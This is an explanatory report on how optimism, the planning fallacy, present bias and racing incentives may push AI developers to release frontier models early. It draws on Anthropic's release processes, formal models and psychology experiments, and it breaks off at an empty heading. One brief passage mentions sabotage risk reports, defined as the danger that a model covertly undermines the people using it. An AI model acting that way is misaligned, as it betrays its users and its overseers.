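# Cognitive biases and deadline pressure in frontier AI release decisions

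## How a frontier model is released and which biases are in question

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. When a developer has nearly finished a model, it faces a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom, when and with what safeguards. More testing may reveal a dangerous ability or a hole in the safeguards, but it takes time, and a rival may launch first.

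Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented several errors in judgement and choice that could lead a company to rush a release. People are too optimistic, underestimate how long their work will take, and give too much weight to whatever is close at hand. It is hard to establish whether these errors affect release dates, because a company in a race can also hurry without misjudging anything.

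### One release, step by step

Anthropic released its large language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a document that reports the tests and the reasons for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the release decision in unusual detail.

Anthropic first trained the model on a large mix of public and private data, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into a usable assistant. In reinforcement learning, feedback from people and other AI models steers a model towards better answers. During training, staff saved snapshots, or copies of the model at different points, and tested them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Some snapshots had gone through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without it, which refuse far less and so show more accurately what the model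 can do. Some snapshots did better on questions about weapons, others on hacking or working independently. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the scores of every snapshot in its assessment, including the highest.

Specialist teams for biology and cybersecurity, and a newly formed team named Takeoff Intel, then summarised their findings in a capability report. A separate group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed the report and wrote a critique. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Anthropic has committed to maintain under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks. The company consulted outside experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, Alignment Stress Testing commented on that version too, and the two officials made the decision.

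The policy then in force set out levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels, and the capability thresholds that required each one. The officer and the chief executive determined that Opus 4.6 could be released under level 3, which was a narrower decision than whether to release the model or hold it back. Anthropic's account of the release decision explains that choice but not the release date.

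Test scores did not settle the matter either. One threshold for level 4 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the automated tests that the company used to rule this out, so Anthropic relied on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. On biological weapons, experts in a trial got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor, and the model still made errors that ruined the protocols. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but admitted that this was less clear than it would like. On hacking, the model had saturated all of the company's tests. Wishful thinking can influence the results of a staff survey much more easily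 than it can change how people read a clear failing score.

Anthropic partly avoided the problem by promising a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model might covertly undermine the people using it. Anthropic kept the promise for Opus 4.6, but published the report on 10 February, after the launch.

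Anthropic gave the model to successively wider groups, a practice called staged deployment. Its own staff tried the model in internal pilots, and outside users who had opted in tried it in an external pilot. Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other external evaluators, meaning organizations outside the developer, also tested it. The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access and the deadline for its findings. Anthropic took staged deployment further in June 2026, when it released a single model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic said it had spent months improving those safeguards and now judged them robust enough for everyone.

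The release procedure keeps changing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, within weeks of the Opus 4.6 launch. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company still published a system card with every release, but its fuller risk reports covered all its models at once and came out on a separate schedule. External evaluators' results now fed into launch decisions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have similar frameworks.

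### Where the date comes from

None of these steps produces a date. Testing can delay a launch, but the day itself usually has some other origin:

- **Rivals' launches.** A developer that comes second with a similar model loses attention and customers. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.
- **Company events.** A developer conference has a stage, a programme and an audience months before the model is ready.
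- **Investors and share listings.** Executives who are raising money, or preparing to sell shares to the public, want a strong product on the market beforehand.
- **Computing contracts.** The bills for chips and data centres arrive whether or not the new model is earning anything.
- **Promises to customers.** A business that has planned its own product around the next model will ask when it is coming.

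A developer's own pace of releases adds to the pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and its card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. At that rate of three releases in nine weeks, a month's delay to one model runs into the launch of the next.

Some of these dates are firmer than others. A company can move an internal target with an email, but moving a conference is expensive and public. A developer that fears a rival's launch is working to a deadline it has partly imagined, since nobody outside the rival knows when the launch will come.

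### Four biases

*Optimism bias* is the tendency to think good outcomes are more likely, and bad ones less likely, than the evidence warrants. In a release decision, it would show up in the risk estimates. In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. By 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm of this kind as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. One upward revision doesn't prove bias, since a careful forecaster also raises a risk estimate when the news is bad. A long series of revisions, nearly all of them upward, would be much more suspicious.

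The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks overran. Picture a team that allows ten days for its tests of dangerous capabilities because the tests take ten days to run. Last time the test software broke, and the time before that a result looked wrong and somebody had to repeat it. The plan has no room for either. (During the evaluation of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff were fixing test infrastructure under time pressure.)

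*Present bias* means giving extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks, which leads people to reverse an earlier plan when the time comes to act on it. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI recounts. A company gives up little when it makes such a promise. Just before a launch, however, waiting means losing revenue immediately, while the benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of future harm, is still remote. A developer with present bias could therefore make the promise sincerely and still break it.

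*Escalation of commitment* is continuing a course of action because of what one has already invested in it. Suppose a late test reveals a serious flaw in a model that is almost ready. The developer can patch the flaw and release the model, or retrain from an earlier snapshot. The money already spent on training is gone either way, so the choice should depend only on future costs and risks. A manager who argues that the company has come too far to turn back is letting past spending influence the choice.

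A fixed release date affects how all four biases operate. Without one, the planning fallacy only makes a model late, because the launch can be postponed until the tests are finished. With one, the same error leaves the tests unfinished in the final week. That is a bad time to decide whether to release the model, because the harm from a delay would be immediate, spending is at its highest, and the incomplete results contain few findings that would justify a postponement. Optimism then leads decision-makers to assume that the missing results would be favorable.

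### Mistake, incentive or salesmanship

Suppose a developer schedules six weeks of testing, does three and launches. Bias is only one of the possible reasons.

Its leaders may mistakenly believe that three weeks were enough to find anything serious. Or they may be responding correctly to their incentives. They know that the other three weeks might have turned up something, but judge that coming second would hurt the company more, and they may be right. People outside the company, who would bear much of the harm from a bad release and get little of the revenue, might well choose differently. Clearer thinking inside the company would not remove that conflict of interest. A third possibility is strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately making a forecast too favourable in order to win approval or funds. In that case, the project's head would have told the board that three weeks was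 enough while knowing that it wasn't.

Mistaken beliefs, incentives and misrepresentation look the same from outside the company. To tell them apart, one would need the private forecasts that staff wrote before testing began. If those forecasts were sincere but repeatedly wrong in the same direction, the problem is mistaken beliefs. If they were accurate and the company launched anyway, the problem is incentives. A gap between the forecasts and what staff told the board points to misrepresentation.

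A change in circumstances can also help show whether a company is hurrying because of the race or because it sincerely believes its model is safe. If a rival announces a month's delay, a company that was hurrying because of the race has a reason to use the month for tests, while one that believes its model is safe does not. Showing forecasters the record of past overruns is a similar test. A sincere forecaster may lengthen the estimate, but one who deliberately underestimated already knew the record and has no new reason to revise.

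Present bias fits this scheme badly because it requires no false belief about the model. It shows up when people reverse a decision although nothing relevant has changed. For example, the same people who chose in March to wait for the full tests might decide in June to skip them. In practice, something relevant has usually happened in between. If a competitor launched unexpectedly in May, that would be a good reason to reconsider, and the reversal would no longer be evidence of present bias.

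### Earlier attempts to apply the research

People concerned about AI have been drawing on this psychology for two decades. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter published in an Oxford collection in 2008, reviewed ten groups of findings and argued that the same errors would affect people who assess threats to all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was not writing about AI product launches, which hardly existed at the time, but several of his points apply to them. He treated the planning fallacy as overconfidence about schedules. He cited an experiment in which time pressure made people more inclined to assume that whatever is beneficial must also be low in risk. He also noted that people overestimate the chance that many likely things will all go right. For example, seven independent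 events that are each 90 per cent likely will all happen only about 48 per cent of the time. A safe release likewise requires several things to go right together, since the tests must measure the right thing, the safeguards must hold and the monitoring must catch what slips past.

Drawing on work by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, Yudkowsky explained that people who want a particular answer ask whether the evidence *allows* a welcome conclusion, but whether it *compels* an unwelcome one. A person who gains from a launch may therefore come to believe sincerely that the model is ready, which makes it hard to separate incentive from mistaken belief. The wording of a threshold also matters, because "Can we rule out that the model is this dangerous?" is a much harder test to pass than "Have we shown that it is?"

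Yudkowsky also warns in the chapter that knowing about biases makes it easy to dismiss anyone one disagrees with. He wanted critics to find a factual error before discussing the psychology behind it, asking, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He used himself as an example, having once put a 90 per cent chance on artificial intelligence being developed between 2005 and 2025, a figure he later thought was gibberish. By his standard, anyone who calls a release biased must first show that somebody's estimate was wrong.

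In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang, cognitive scientists at Carleton University in Canada, described how each bias they covered might affect developers, researchers or policymakers, and what might correct it. They connected the planning fallacy to work on strict timelines, such as launching a product before a competitor. They also suggested that developers in a race may be especially prone to the illusion of control, which is overestimating one's control over a situation, and may test too little as a result. They based this on research linking the illusion to stressful and competitive settings. They declined to draw general conclusions about optimism because it varies so much between people and so often coexists with pessimism.

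Davies and Roy-Stang picked biases they perceived as relevant to AI and dropped those for which they could find no meaningful example, so the length of their list is not evidence that developers have these biases. Neither they nor Yudkowsky included a section on present bias or escalation of commitment, two of the errors that a launch date seems most likely to cause. Both works also argue by analogy. Unlike a student who misjudges when a thesis will be finished, a developer's staff may have a stress-testing team reviewing the plan, far more money at stake and much more practice. Those differences could weaken or strengthen the bias.

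Neither work includes measurements from inside an AI developer. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and Davies and Roy-Stang asked for field studies, including a simple check of whether AI safety teams finish their work in the time they planned. Without such studies, the case has to rely on other evidence: formal models of when to stop testing, laboratory experiments, research on groups and managers, the record of deadlines in other industries, and whatever AI developers have disclosed about themselves.

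## Models of the decision to release or keep testing

Suppose a developer has a finished model and could test it for one more week. The extra week helps only if the model has a serious flaw and the tests find it. Call the chance of a serious flaw *p*, the chance that a week of testing finds it *d*, the loss if the flawed model ships *L*, and the cost of a week's delay *C*. The developer should test for another week if

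*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

In a hypothetical case where *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.5 and *L* is 1,000, another week of testing is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. If a week's delay costs 15, the developer should keep testing by this rule.

The rule also determines when to stop testing. If a week of tests finds nothing, the probability of a flaw, *p*, falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A second week is then worth only about 13, so the developer should release the model.

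Among other simplifications, this model assumes that the developer can fix any problem it finds at no extra cost and that every week of testing is equally useful. A test that needs three weeks to produce any result would look worthless if the developer considered one week at a time.

### Optimism and incentives

An optimistic developer might put *p* at 0.02 instead of 0.05. Another week then seems worth only 10, and the developer releases the model. The break-even value of *p* is 0.03, so an error of two or three percentage points can change the decision, and nobody can estimate the chance of a serious flaw that precisely.

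Optimism about the tests has different effects. A developer that overrates *d* will overestimate the value of another week of testing, but will also find a clean result too reassuring. If it believes the tests catch 90 per cent of flaws when they catch half, one clean week will lower its estimate of *p* from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, instead of the correct 2.6 per cent.

Suppose instead that an unbiased developer estimates *p* correctly but has a rival close behind. A week's delay now costs 30 because the rival may launch first. Testing is still worth 25, so the developer releases the model. Or suppose delay costs only 15, but outsiders would bear most of the harm, and the developer would lose 400 rather than 1,000. Another week of testing is then worth 10 to the developer, the same value the optimist gave it, so the developer again releases the model.

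### Impatience on the day

Economists usually represent present bias with the beta-delta model. In ordinary discounting, the value of a future benefit shrinks by the same factor, δ (delta), for every period of delay. Someone who discounts this way and prefers the later of two rewards will still prefer it when the earlier one is due. The beta-delta model multiplies the value of all future benefits by a further factor, β (beta), which is below 1 for a person with present bias. The weights on benefits now and in each of the next three periods are 1, βδ, βδ² and βδ³. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) used these weights to study why people might want to put their savings in pensions and houses, where they cannot easily spend them.

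Over a few weeks δ is so close to 1 that it hardly matters. A month before the launch, both the cost of delay and the benefit of testing are in the future, so β shrinks both. The developer compares 25β with 15β and plans to test. On launch day the cost of delay is immediate and counts in full, while the avoided harm is still in the future. The developer now compares 25β with 15 and releases the model if β is below 0.6.

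That would be a strong bias, since *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* reports an average β of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. A milder bias reverses only close decisions. If delay cost 20 instead of 15, any β below 0.8 would be enough to reverse the decision. The example also requires that delay hurts immediately. Lost revenue may not, because the losses are spread over months, but telling staff and investors that the launch is postponed probably does.

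In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) applied the model to a person who must do something exactly once and decides in each period whether to do it now or wait. People with present bias procrastinate when the burden is immediate and the benefit comes later, and act too soon when the order is reversed. A release involves both kinds of task, because building the tests is tedious now and useful later, while launching is rewarding now and possibly harmful later. A developer with present bias would therefore tend to start testing late and stop early.

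A developer that knows it has present bias may still release too early, as one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples suggests. Someone can see one film on any of four Saturdays, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. A patient person waits for the last. A person with a β of 0.5 counts any future reward at half its value. If they don't know they have this bias, they wait until the third Saturday and go then, because 8 now beats half of 13. If they do know, they go on the first Saturday, because they expect that they would otherwise go on the second, and 3 now beats half of 5.

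A person who knows about the bias does worse. They foresee that they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would be choosing between 5 now and 8 later. The later 8 would feel like only 4, so they would take the 5. Expecting that, on the first Saturday they choose between 3 now and a later 5 that feels like 2.5, and they see the worst film. Similarly, executives who expect to cut the tests short eventually have less reason to hold out today. Knowing about the bias does help in one way, because only people who expect to give in will look for a way to bind themselves.

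All this describes one person's choices, and a company's executives may not behave collectively like one impatient person.

### When training runs late

The planning fallacy can reduce the time available for testing. Suppose a company fixes a launch for the end of week 12 and plans eight weeks of training followed by four of testing. If training overruns by 30 per cent, it takes 10.4 weeks and leaves 1.6 for testing, a cut of 60 per cent. Because training takes twice as long as testing in this plan, each 1 per cent overrun in training removes 2 per cent of the testing time, and an overrun of 50 per cent removes all of it. If the tests also take 30 per cent longer than planned, the team will finish less than a third of them in 1.6 weeks.

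The testing rule shows that a late schedule does not by itself make a company release a model too early. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 25 per cent at the start and the other figures are the same as in the first example. Under the rule, the developer should test for four weeks, and clean results would lower the chance of a flaw to about 2 per cent. After only 1.6 clean weeks, the chance is still about 10 per cent, and another week of testing is worth about 50 in that example's units. An unbiased developer would postpone the launch unless a week's delay cost more than that.

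### Races

The testing rule treats the loss from delay as given. In a race, that loss depends on what rivals do, and their choices depend on what they expect everyone else to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

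No team in the model misjudges anything. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing on its own. In the simplest version, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team trims its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. Against this, it has made a disaster slightly more likely in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

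*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams it is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. Every team would do better if all of them chose full safety, but each would then gain by cutting its own.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and stays at two thirds if both capabilities are public. A team that finds out it is weak compensates by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI developers can see one another's products and test scores, so their situation is closer to the informed versions of the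 race. But extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. A weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

These percentages are a poor guide to real launches, because the model has a single race in which only the first team to finish gets to build its AI. In reality, AI companies release models every few months, and the second to launch still finds customers. But the model does show that developers with accurate beliefs can still race, and that helping them judge risks better could fail to reduce the problem.

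### The most optimistic developer

Companies also disagree about how risky a release is, and the least worried may influence how soon the others release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each independently estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors but are right on average.

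Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone would go ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 50 per cent. The group acts too often even though none of its members is biased, because a single estimate above zero is enough for the action to go ahead.

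The testing rule shows how this might work among AI developers. Suppose five of them have similar models, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. They estimate that chance at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 per cent, so their average is right. If delay costs 15, only the developer with the 2 per cent estimate releases its model. Its launch raises the cost of delay for the rest to 30. Testing is now worthwhile only for a developer whose estimate is above 6 per cent, so three more release their models and only the developer with the 8 per cent estimate keeps testing.

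The comparison with AI releases is imperfect because Bostrom and colleagues considered a single action that has the same value whoever takes it, whereas each developer has its own model and can usefully keep testing it after a rival's launch. The comparison works best when the first release can't be undone, such as when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

The curse also makes optimism bias harder to measure. The first developers to launch tend to be those that happened to underestimate the risk, so early launchers will look overconfident even if developers as a group are not. To correct for this, a researcher would also need the estimates of the developers that waited.

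People who know they are in this situation can raise the bar for acting. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each of four people should go ahead only if their own estimate is at least 1, instead of whenever it is above 0. They also proposed deferring to the group, perhaps through a majority vote. But they admitted that history offers doubtful support for deferring, since mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, responds to this point. The curse can also work in the opposite direction when any member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, so a company that gave each of many reviewers a veto would release too few models.

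### Two recent models of AI release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a developer should let defenders use a new model before everyone else gets it. It focuses on cybersecurity, where the same model can help software makers repair security holes and help attackers exploit them.

In this model, the developer moves first and commits to a window, measured in weeks, during which defenders have the new AI model and attackers have only the previous one. The two sides then compete over the same few security holes for 48 weeks. The defender must find a hole, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the hole and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the published patch. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. The developer's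 payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed cost for each week that attackers have to wait.

When both sides get each new model at once, better models help defenders little. Moving both sides from OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged. Both sides work faster, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete, and users don't install patches any sooner. Giving defenders a head start helps them much more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues also varied the success probabilities at random to allow for uncertainty. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of these trials, depending on which two successive models they compared.

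The case for a head start is much stronger than the case for making it 24 weeks long. The 24-week figure assumes two security holes, and with only one, the best window was 12 weeks. The success probabilities came from a panel of five experts simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they picked a value from the range in which the choice of window was not trivial. A higher cost makes the best window shorter.

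The developer in this model is also unusually well placed to wait, because it has no competitors, treats the defender's welfare as its own and keeps to the window it announced. A developer with present bias would struggle to stick to that window, because every week it would face the immediate downsides of withholding its AI model. The best window is therefore more a standard for judging real developers than a prediction of what they will do.

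*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) tries to explain why AI companies go quiet for long periods, release a burst of small updates and occasionally launch something very different. The model has one rational firm with no rivals. The firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which drifts at random. It can make a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which is expensive and hard to reverse. It also controls how often it publishes results on performance and safety. Buyers adopt the product once their opinion of it is high enough.

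The firm's best policy is to patch when the state of the product falls to a lower threshold and pivot when it rises to an upper one. Near either threshold, the firm stops publishing results for a short, announced period. Without new results, buyers' opinion moves smoothly instead of jumping, and Buhai proves that this rules out outcomes in which the firm chooses at random between acting and waiting. The firm also benefits from not publishing when buyers are about to adopt, because a bad result could put them off for some time, while a good one would hardly speed them up.

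Buhai predicts that a company will publish fewer results just before a major release, then many at once, followed by a cluster of patches. The paper explains how to test this with release notes and similar documents, but leaves the empirical work for later. The model leaves out testing and harm to outsiders, so it can't show whether a release comes too early. In the model, a company can sensibly stay silent and then launch suddenly, so that pattern is weak evidence of a rush. Launch timing also depends on the state of the product, which gives the company no reason to favour the last day of a quarter.

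### How to tell bias from incentive

Sincere forecasts that keep missing in the same direction are a sign of optimism or the planning fallacy. This pattern is easiest to detect in schedules, because every project provides a result to compare with the forecast. If a team is as likely to finish early as late, the chance of ten late finishes in a row is about 1 in 1,000, provided that the delays are unrelated. Forecasts of serious flaws are much harder to check because such flaws are rare. If a developer puts the risk at 2 per cent per release when it is really 5 per cent, there is still a 36 per cent chance that 20 releases will pass without a serious flaw and its optimism will look justified.

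Present bias can lead people to reverse a plan without any new information. To detect this, researchers have to ask the same people for their choice at least twice, once in advance and once when it is time to act. In most laboratory studies, researchers ask only once, and the experimental paper *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* criticises this as not a true test of inconsistency.

A developer's plans for its next model can also help distinguish present bias from competitive pressure. A developer with present bias will sincerely promise full testing for a model due in six months while cutting short the tests of one due on Friday. A developer that expects the race to continue has no reason to make that promise unless its rivals do the same.

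Bunching of releases just before particular dates is harder to interpret. If the harm from delay grows smoothly, launches should be scattered across the calendar, according to when each model passes its tests. A cluster before a certain date suggests that the date influences the decision. That influence can be reasonable, since missing a conference can have serious consequences and a manager whose bonus depends on quarterly results has a good reason to release before the quarter ends. Bunching points to bias only when nothing real depends on the date, as with an internal target chosen because it was a round number of weeks away. Even then, the staff may have worked faster to meet it. To check, a researcher could compare the flaws found after these launches with those found after launches at other times. If the models released just before the date have more flaws, the developer probably met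 its target by cutting tests.

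## Laboratory experiments on optimism, schedules and impatience

Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how strong optimism, the planning fallacy and present bias are, mostly in studies of students doing small tasks with little money at stake. People reliably finish later than they predict. Researchers still dispute whether people are too optimistic about risk, and they have found only mild present bias in most experiments.

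### Finishing later than predicted

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 64 per cent longer. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and about half finished later than their own worst-case prediction. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger.

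To test whether the students had named early dates to look good, Buehler and colleagues asked about 100 others to predict when they would finish everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They told some of them that the study was testing the accuracy of their predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. School tasks took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8. The students had been 74 per cent certain of meeting their predictions for these tasks, and 37 per cent of them did. People can therefore underestimate how long a task will take without intending to mislead anyone, though a company has reasons to misrepresent its schedule that these students lacked.

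The researchers also had 78 students say their thoughts aloud while making a prediction. About 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for the work and how it would go. Only 3 per cent concerned possible obstacles, and 7 per cent concerned past projects, nearly all of which had gone well. A list of safety tests with a duration for each is the same kind of plan.

Deadlines strongly affected when people finished. Among students whose school tasks had an outside deadline, the work was due in 12.9 days on average. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, and about 80 per cent met the deadline. In another experiment, the researchers assigned students a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those given a week finished after 4.3 days, and those given two weeks finished after 9.1. People who underestimate a task can therefore still meet a firm deadline, but they lose the spare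 time they expected to have before it. Before a release, developers would use that time to repeat a failed test or fix the problems it found.

Outside observers made the opposite error. For each student in one group doing the tutorial, three other students predicted when that person would finish, using the person's plans, past record or both. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days and the people doing the work predicted 5.5, but the work took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, while almost none of the people doing the work mentioned their own. But the observers were no more accurate. An external evaluator who expects testing to take longer than the developer does isn't necessarily right.

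The overrun was 64 per cent for theses, 24 per cent for that group's tutorial and 18 per cent for a set of short school projects. In the earlier example of eight weeks of training followed by four of testing, an 18 per cent overrun in training would leave about two and a half weeks for tests, and a 64 per cent overrun would leave none.

Later researchers have found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on one possible remedy. But it is not universal. In *From Origami to Software Development*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) reviewed research from psychology, engineering and management and found that people often overestimate the time short tasks take and underestimate the time long ones take. Part of that pattern may be statistical, because a task that runs late for any reason is more likely to be counted as long.

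Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) point out in *Time Predictions* that work can also finish late when the planner isn't optimistic by temperament. Suppose a test programme has five stages, one after another. Each usually takes a week, but one time in five it takes three. A planner who adds up the usual times gets five weeks, while the true average is seven. The chance that every stage takes its usual week is only about 33 per cent. A company that gives the job to whichever team promises the earliest date makes a late finish more likely, because the earliest promise is likely to be too early.

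### Experienced programmers and AI tools

Experienced professionals, like students, can misjudge how long their work will take. METR (2025), a nonprofit organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on large open-source projects that they knew well. The programmers chose 246 tasks, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. They forecast that the tools would save them 24 per cent of their time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards the programmers still believed that the tools had saved them 20 per cent.

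The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect may have been small, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from a 24 per cent saving. METR considered the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up much more robust than the finding that AI slows programmers down.

Suppose a job takes ten hours without AI. A programmer who trusted the forecast would allow 7.6 hours and need 11.9, an overrun of 57 per cent. The students' error with their theses was about as large, but the cause may be different. The planning fallacy means ignoring what is known about how long similar work took in the past, and these programmers had only a short record with these new tools. A frontier developer whose staff use AI to write and run safety tests has to make a similar forecast each time the tools improve.

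In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18 per cent less time for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the original trial and 4 per cent less for the newcomers, but both estimates were consistent with no change. METR thought the data unreliable and the true speedup probably larger. More programmers were refusing to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter, more intensive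 experiments and fixed tasks.

The slowdown of early 2025 is thus a poor guide to current tools. The follow-up can't show whether programmers now forecast better, because there is no reliable result to compare their forecasts with. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. They may have been more cautious because they remembered the error in the earlier trial, but their estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

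### Optimism about risk

Optimism about risk is harder to measure than optimism about schedules, because many feared events never happen. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they rated themselves about 15 per cent more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and about 20 per cent less likely to experience the bad ones.

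If a developer underestimated the chance of a serious flaw by a fifth, it would estimate a true 5 per cent chance at 4 per cent. It would still continue testing in the earlier example, where delay costs 15 and the break-even chance is 3 per cent. An error of this size would change the decision only if the true chance were fairly close to break-even.

The students' answers in Weinstein's study may not show bias. Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that unbiased people can produce the same pattern when an event is rare. If 5 people in 100 will suffer some misfortune and everyone knows who they are, the other 95 correctly say that they are less likely than average to suffer it. The five are 20 times as likely as average, but if the scale stops at "much more likely", their answers can't offset the other 95, and the group looks optimistic. Serious flaws in AI models may also be rare, so most developers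 calling their own model safer than average would be weak evidence of bias.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chances of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, showed them how common each one was, and later asked again. The volunteers changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. If executives did the same, a clean safety test would reassure them more than an equally informative bad result would worry them.

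In *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016), Shah, Harris and colleagues objected that people who reason perfectly can show the same asymmetry. Suppose two people both think that the average risk of burglary is 30 per cent. One lives in a rough area and puts her odds at twice the average, which makes her risk 46 per cent. She learns that the average is actually 20 per cent and lowers her estimate to 33. The other lives somewhere quiet and puts his odds at half the average, which makes his risk 18 per cent. He learns that the average is actually 40 per cent and raises his estimate to 25. Both had misjudged the average by ten points and both followed Bayes' rule, yet the good news moved her estimate by 13 points and the bad news moved his by only 7.

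Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic Update Bias Holds Firm*, replied that those experiments had flaws, and that people still updated more optimistically than Bayes' rule allows once the analysis corrected for those flaws. But Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism Where There Is None*, found the same asymmetric updating for neutral events, where neither direction counts as good news. Optimism can't explain that result, so experiments using this method only weakly support the claim that AI developers discount bad news.

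### Impatience about money and work

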